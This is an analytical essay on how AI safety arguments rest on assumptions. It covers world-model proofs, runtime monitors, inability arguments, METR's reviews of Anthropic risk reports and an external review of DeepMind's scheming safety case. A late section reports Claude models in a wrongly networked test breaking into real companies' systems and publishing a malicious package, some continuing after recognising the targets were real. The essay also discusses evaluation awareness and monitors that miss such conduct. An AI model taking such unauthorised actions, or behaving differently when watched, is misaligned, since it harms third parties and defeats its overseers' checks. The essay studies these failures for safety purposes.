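Fisac's check could detect the fan because it measured a force that the safety proof had only assumed. A monitor can't do this if it relies on the same assumption as the proof. *Model meets reality* (2015), a blog post by a programming-languages research group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD PL), describes such a case. The researchers had spent months proving that their monitor would keep a quadcopter inside a rectangular box. The monitor would let the pilot fly freely inside the box and override any command that would take the quadcopter out of it.

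The researchers' model had no wind. When wind pushed the real quadcopter out of the box, it got stuck there, because the monitor's logic blocked its return whatever the pilot did. The theorem still held, because the quadcopter could never be outside the box in the model, so the researchers had not needed to prove anything about what would happen there. They proposed also proving that the quadcopter returns quickly from outside the box, but they had not yet tested this idea and said a constant wind might defeat even that.

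The pilot could see this failure, but a shared error can also go undetected. One example is the cart whose position sensor always reads 0.5 metres too long. Model invalidation compares distances travelled, so the offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. A plant monitor checks that the distance falls by the speed multiplied by the time, and it does. The Kalman filter's predictions contain the same offset as the readings, so the prediction errors still average zero. All three checks pass until the cart hits the wall. To find the error, the engineers need a measurement that doesn't come from that sensor, such as a switch on the floor that the cart rolls over 15 metres from the wall.

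## The dispute over proving AI systems safe against a world model

To prove the cart safe, engineers have to model one brake and one wall. An AI system that runs a power grid or screens orders for synthetic DNA can affect far more than that. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose that developers prove powerful AI systems safe in the same conditional way. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

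- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change the world.
- A safety specification defines which changes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and supplies a proof or a proved limit on the probability of failure.

Proponents of such proofs argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in AI systems. Testers may miss a serious fault, and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof would cover every case in the world model, including those that nobody thought to test.

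The verifier can check each of the AI system's outputs, such as a plan or a program, instead of analysing the system itself, and block any output it can't prove safe. This answers one objection from Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. But the proof then depends heavily on the world model.

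### What the world model has to cover

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it:

- Level 0: no explicit model. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned range of cause-and-effect models. Developers test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
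- Level 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A sorting program can meet a Level 5 requirement, but no braking rule can, because a floor could always be too slippery for the rule to work. Developers can also combine levels, for example by using a strict model of a machine's sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

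The model has to represent what its builders don't know. If they can assign a probability to something, the uncertainty is Bayesian. If they have no basis for a probability, the uncertainty is Knightian, and the model contains a set of possibilities. The verifier's guarantee must then hold for every possibility in the set. Suppose the cart fails to stop in 2% of runs on a clean floor and 10% on an oily one. If the floor is oily one day in eight, the overall failure rate is 3%. If nobody knows how often it is oily, the verifier can guarantee only that the rate is at most 10%.

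Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Their world model would instead contain a range of actions a person might take, and the verifier would have to prove the system safe for all of them.

Such a model over-approximates reality, meaning it allows everything that can happen and usually some things that can't. Its predictions are vague, but if it leaves nothing out, whatever is safe in the model is also safe in the world.

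A system has to be more cautious if its world model assumes less. Suppose a car's world model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. Someone standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could be in front of it in half a second. If people may be standing anywhere along the road, the verifier can approve a speed only if the car can stop within that time. With brakes of 5 m/s² and no delay, the limit is 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. To let the car drive at a normal speed, the designers have to add an assumption, perhaps that people look before they step into the road, which could be false.

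Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model itself weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99.9% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million.

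The proof can't establish that ε is so low. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 million independent test steps without an error. The limit must also hold at every step, whatever has happened before. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, in which past tests are a poor guide.

### Estimates and guarantees

Critics with a background in applied mathematics object that proofs apply to symbols, while models of complicated physical systems give estimates. For example, engineers formally verified the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

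The critics expect biology to be much harder. Even a perfect simulation of a human body would need data about that body to start from. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that they need only a safe limit, not an exact prediction. The pedestrian example supports them because its speed limit can be set without data about anyone's brain. But that limit is so low that the designers would soon replace it with an estimate of how pedestrians usually behave, which supports the critics.

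An estimate from a good model can still be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Critics would rightly call 0.4% an estimate, but few people would want to build bridges without the theory.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "guarantee". In an online discussion of provably safe driving, one participant suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The writer whose essay was being discussed liked the phrase and renamed the essay. The phrase is more accurate than "guarantee", but researchers would have to consider how much each assumption covers as well as count them, because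 the single assumption "the world model is correct" could contain thousands of others.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of several approaches to AI safety, but objects that a proof against a world model has "just moved" the problem "around a bit", since someone must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers spend that time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

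Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. Regulators and outsiders can then challenge them. But making an assumption explicit helps only if someone notices when it is wrong. In Selvaraj and colleagues' example of a faulty car, anyone who read the model carefully could have found the obstacle that jumps out of the way, yet the proof succeeded anyway.

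Threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit, so that benefit alone doesn't justify the additional work of a proof. A better reason is that a verifier can check every combination of events the model allows, while people working through a list of threats by hand will miss some, particularly in a large system. But a verifier can't add a threat that is missing from the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If AI can do that, they reason, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a hostile system needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong. The system's knowledge of the world might also take a form that no human can audit.

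Their remaining defence is to check the world model with runtime monitors and keep a backup system ready, as engineers already do for cars and drones. Developers could also approve the AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down unless the verifier approves it again.

Monitoring can still be necessary when a system has a safety proof, although one critic remarked that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Fisac and colleagues' drone had a worst-case proof and still needed an online check to survive the wind from a fan. But a backup system cannot correct some errors, such as a dangerous recommendation that people have already acted on.

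### Two safety requirements for a DNA synthesiser

A machine that makes DNA to order is a good test of these arguments because Dalrymple and colleagues describe a narrow and a broad requirement for DNA synthesis.

The narrow requirement is that the machine provably can't make certain pathogens. In a stricter version, it can make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The world model then has to describe the machine's software, electronics and chemistry, but not what DNA does in a human body. The verifier has to prove that no order can make the machine produce an unapproved sequence.

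This proof still assumes that the electronics work as specified, that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the model, and that the board judged each sequence correctly. But engineers can inspect the machine, and biologists can review the list one sequence at a time. If a monitor detects a fault, the machine can refuse all orders, which is usually safe. The drawback is that researchers with a new sequence have to wait for the board to judge it.

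The broad requirement is that an AI system prove, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. To do this, the world model must describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on a similar idea from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

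A defender replied that Tegmark and Omohundro meant only a list of approved sequences. That reply may resolve the dispute about their paper, but the objection still applies to the broad requirement.

Over-approximation helps a little. For example, defenders have suggested rejecting any viral sequence that encodes a protein that could help the virus enter a human cell. This rule would avoid the need to simulate a whole body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. However, the model of how proteins interact would have to be complete, and the rule covers only one way a sequence could do harm. If the designers widen the model to include every harm they can't rule out, the verifier will reject almost every new sequence.

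A monitor adds little protection here, because the DNA may have left the laboratory long before anyone notices that the model was wrong.

The narrow proof works because it leaves the biology to the board. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that this also moves the problem, but it does so to people who can examine one sequence at a time, whereas the broad proof requires a theory that covers all sequences.

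### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice in which the proposal's writers have taken part. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

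In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine UK teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Seven months later, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

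ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical industries. The programme had been meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of providing AI than an open chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and progress in AI had falsified it. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

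ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity and on an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write formal models and check proofs about them. It lists 22 theory projects for the toolkit, with goals that include languages for over-approximating a wide range of real systems. In cybersecurity, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

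In physical industries, the results so far are useful but preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. ARIA says the team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The work has not yet tested whether a proof based on such a model would hold in a real supply chain.

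The evidence from software is much stronger. Ammann cites an earlier US programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

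These results remove much of the doubt about the verifier, at least for software, but not the doubt about world models. A proof about a program needs a model of the permitted inputs, the attacker's abilities and the processor. Engineers designed the processor and can write down its rules, but nobody has comparable rules for a human body or an economy. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

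Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says this can't substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A verified firewall can protect a power station from attackers, including AI systems, but verifying the firewall doesn't show that an AI system running the station will make safe decisions.

ARIA still hopes to extend its work to energy grids, transport and medical devices as its tools improve, but it has lowered its ambitions for some of the broadest tasks. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues imagined an AI system that would propose geoengineering measures and prove that they stabilise the climate. Ammann's plan also covers climate science, but the goal there is to make models easier to audit and combine, not to certify AI systems that act on their own.

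## What AI safety arguments assume about capability and containment

Developers can argue for an AI control protocol (the restrictions and checks they put around an AI system) without modelling the whole world. Like the cart's guarantee, the argument is conditional, but it usually rests on test results and expert judgement instead of a proof.

Suppose a company has an AI system write software on machines with no internet connection, while a monitor reviews everything it does. The company's argument that this is safe typically needs four assumptions:

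- There is an upper limit on what the system can do. For example, it can't carry out a complicated plan over several weeks without the monitor noticing.
- The company's tests measure that limit, so a system that exceeded it would have shown this in testing.
- The system behaves in use much as it behaved in the tests.
- The surroundings are as isolated as the company believes. The machines really are offline, and the monitor really is running.

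The cart's guarantee had similar assumptions about its brake, its sensor and the floor. Unlike a brake, though, an AI system might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. In a safety case, it is a possible defeater, a specific reason why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is sound, because accurate test results can still be a poor guide to what the system does in use.

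Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind, using eight claims about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims or habits that their developers did not intend. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Later claims concern how likely safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned anyway. Anthropic rates prevention as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is severe, affects everything the model does, and is unknown to anyone. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong: covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, and capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

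### Why a test score is only a lower bound

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. It is attractive because developers don't have to know the system's aims, which they can't observe directly. The argument can be very convincing when the system is weak. For example, a model that loses track of a task after ten minutes can't run a secret project for a month.

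For a stronger system, developers need tests, and a test shows only what the model achieved with particular instructions, tools and time. Someone else may get more out of the same model. Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can reach, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and the measured one. If s is the measured score, g the elicitation gap and L the score at which the harm becomes possible, the inability argument requires

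s + g < L.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and its developers judge that a model that could score 60% would be dangerous. Their margin is 20 points. The test doesn't show how much higher the model could score with better elicitation, so they need separate evidence that the gain would be less than 20 points.

A model that fails a task in testing may still succeed for a user who simply makes more attempts. Suppose a model fails all of 20 independent attempts. A model with a 14% chance of success per attempt would do this about 5% of the time, so the developers can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, a user who makes 20 more attempts and can recognise a correct result has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Clearer instructions, better tools or additional training could also raise the success rate.

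METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, disputed one such upper limit in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examines a report on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It gave the model a private space for its reasoning and treated the score as roughly the most the model could achieve. METR expected more training to raise the score further.

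Anthropic then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. So a score is a lower bound only if the test is sound. METR became slightly less worried about this capability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had uncaught mistakes.

Upper limits on capability are harder to establish for stronger models. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper bound quickly. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR concluded that it could not bound the model's capabilities without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes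 misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. This judgement about the kinds of mistakes the model makes could be right, but it is not a measured limit.

METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. An outside reviewer who works this way can catch errors of reasoning, but is less likely to notice that a test measures the wrong thing.

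### Weak subclaims and a conclusion that METR accepted

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 assessed the risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or tampering with the training data of its successors. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on four general claims. METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim.

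| Anthropic's claim | Problems in the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained as Anthropic trains them are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent bad aims | significant | mostly agrees |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6 | at most minor | agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the assessment | significant | uncertain |
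| Its limited abilities make ambitious harmful action very difficult under existing security and monitoring | significant | agrees |

The last two are inability arguments. METR's uncertainty about the third claim also means readers can conclude less from the second, because finding no bad aims is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

One of METR's two main objections was to the assumption that models behave in use as they do in tests. Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised them as tests and changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

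The other objection was that Anthropic gave "very limited evidence" for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, relying mainly on a small survey of employees. Anthropic made few predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, so there was little that later experience could prove wrong. It also tested whether the model could disguise its reasoning, but without strong elicitation methods such as additional training.

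METR also found a missing assumption. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its conclusion would carry over to similar future models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since that developer might have weaker safeguards. This omission, like that of the condition on the follower's brakes from the statement of the RSS result, can cause harm only when someone applies the conclusion where the missing condition is false.

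The staff survey became more important in Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026, which argued in part that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Such an argument needs a test that the model fails, but most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were by then saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to provide an upper limit on their abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking 16 staff members whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

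According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40%, which is far from a very low risk, would all have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 people surveyed did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After these conversations, fifteen people had chosen the lowest answer and one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only with people whose answers imply a higher risk can still bias the result toward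 lower risk, and a larger survey done the same way would have the same bias.

METR's more basic objection was that the threshold L was in the wrong place, a problem that even a perfect survey would not have fixed. Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to keep the risk low. But if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still become far faster, with many of the same dangers.

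Despite this, METR agreed with both of Anthropic's conclusions, that the risk from sabotage was very low but not negligible, and that the risk from automated research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed with the second conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In the sabotage review, METR also counted several weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence.

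Public use is a reasonable source of evidence about capability. A very large number of people try to get the most out of a popular model, using more varied methods than any test team would think of, so a big elicitation gap should eventually become visible. But a company doesn't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model, or whether to let its own staff use it first. The evidence also applies only to the model people have used. By the time METR had finished reviewing the February report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered.

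### Saturated tests and faster progress

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less sure of it, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

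Anthropic now needed other evidence that its models had not crossed a threshold, and one possible source was the speed of its own research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version's central estimate of how much progress had accelerated was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which is 1.5% below two. Nobody can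 measure the speed of research that precisely. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how small the margin was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR then spent eleven weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. In November it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure behind this conclusion. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

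Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less clear-cut work may be slower.

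Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Public data would also have given a lower number. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent internal models.

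The faster AI progresses, the sooner an inability argument stops being valid. Suppose developers establish that a model is a year of progress, at the old rate, away from a dangerous capability. If progress is twice as fast, they have six months. Using METR's lowest figure, they have about eleven months, and using its highest, about four. A two-month review, about as long as METR's review of the February report, would take a third of the six months.

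METR also applied its findings to the July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), judging from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate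 of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Together, the two trends make inability arguments harder to sustain, because developers need to repeat them more often with tests that give less information each time.

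### A test environment that was supposed to be offline

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which the assumption that a model's surroundings are isolated turned out to be false. The incidents happened while the company was trying to measure its models' capabilities.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

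That search had missed some records. While assembling material for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The total was four incidents and seven runs, not counting a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
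|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that it was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and gained access to a security company's data |
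| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped on concluding that they were real |

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but they set no limits on where it could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, the environment was connected to the internet. Neither knew this until the July search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything either.

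A single false belief weakened several protections at once, most obviously the isolation itself. Anthropic had also run the models without the usual safeguards against misuse, to measure what the underlying models could do. It later wrote that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. The remaining protection was the models' own caution, but the instructions had given them a false reason to think that nothing they found could be real.

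Suppose a company has three protections, each of which fails in 1 in 100 set-ups. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1 in a million. But if all three depend on the same belief about the network, and that belief is wrong in 1 in 100 set-ups, they could all fail together that often. The Warsaw interlock had the same weakness, since one spell of bad weather undermined both conditions that could have released the spoilers.

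The incidents also connect the four assumptions. To find out what a model can do, testers have to remove restrictions and encourage it to do its best, so measuring its capability limit is safe only if the containment holds. A containment error is then most likely to do damage when testers have asked a capable model to attack something.

When METR reviewed the sabotage report in March, nobody had noticed that an early version of the same model had broken into real systems in January. The incident doesn't refute METR's argument, which was about public use of the finished model. But having no known incidents is weaker evidence than having no incidents, especially if nobody has looked hard for them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed in its August risk report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a different safeguard, a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks.

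### The first explanation and the revised one

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) On this account, the models had followed their instructions while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief. Such exercises often use realistic targets, so a system that looked real didn't prove that anything was wrong. But Anthropic added that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

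The main evidence that the models held the false belief was their written reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Early in the run, it also wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then argued that it was in a simulation after all.

By September, Anthropic had revised its July account, which it said had been too definite about Claude's beliefs when the only evidence for them was Claude's own statements. It now identified two faults in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task.

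The most informative new evidence came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the recorded run and edited what it had seen. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible real-world harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, although they should have stopped the behaviour if a mistaken belief had caused it. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

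Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This is a kind of elicitation gap, because the model could recognise a real system but did so less often during the task, when that would have been a reason to stop. Testing the skill in isolation would have overestimated how well the model would use it. Attempts to read the model's internal activity supported the same conclusion, but Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

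The revision also weakened a hopeful observation from July. Of the three models in the first disclosure, only the newest had stopped when it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same record, the model continued the attack in most cases. A model's behaviour can vary between runs, and in July Anthropic had only one run of the newest model to go on, so its stopping may have been luck.

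Neither explanation fully fits Opus 4.7. It correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed, almost without question, that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Clearer instructions might have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have needed much stronger evidence to change its behaviour.

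Anthropic now holds both that the containment failed and that the models behaved badly. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also says that isolation will always be only one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail. These views are compatible. A control protocol is meant to keep a badly behaved model from doing harm, and by that standard a working barrier would have been enough. But the developers had also assumed that the models would behave well, and the incidents are evidence against that assumption, whatever caused the containment to fail.

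Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with other agents, concealed what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to conduct an attack. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with broad access to records and staff.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, but it has since added such tests. It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident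 because it too concluded that the environment was simulated. It shared the error it was supposed to detect, as did the cart's plant monitor with a biased position sensor.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests an improvement, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of what would happen on the real internet. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and in these tests they were right. Testers could find out whether a model would mistake the real world for a simulation only by putting it in the real world, which the isolation was meant to prevent.

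## How the assumptions behind AI control protocols could be stress-tested

Engineers can check the model's assumption about the strength of the cart's brake before there is a crash. They put a number on the assumption, calculate how wrong it could be before the cart hits the wall, and measure the brake. Developers could test the assumptions behind an AI control protocol in the same way. They already do parts of this, but other parts are only proposals, and the most detailed proposal is for a hypothetical company.

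### An outside review of a published inability argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning that it can discover and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth at the level of the most capable humans. A model that lacked either ability would therefore be unable to cause such harm, and DeepMind uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both.

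Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise they relied on published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and searching them for defeaters:

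1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink.
2. The team worked out what DeepMind was claiming, about which system, and in support of which decision.
3. They modelled the deployed system and listed ways in which it could cause severe harm.
4. They went through the argument claim by claim, recorded defeaters, and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.
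5. They wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not establish its conclusion.

Many of their concerns were already visible at the first step, so even a short review can be worthwhile.

Some of the problems were with DeepMind's claim itself. In the headline, DeepMind says that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the argument covers only harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deployment, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

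The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind reasons that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They point to the security company CrowdStrike's faulty software update in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes.

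Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, so they are more relevant to the broad headline than to scheming. But they show that one bad change can cause enormous damage if it gets past ordinary checks, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

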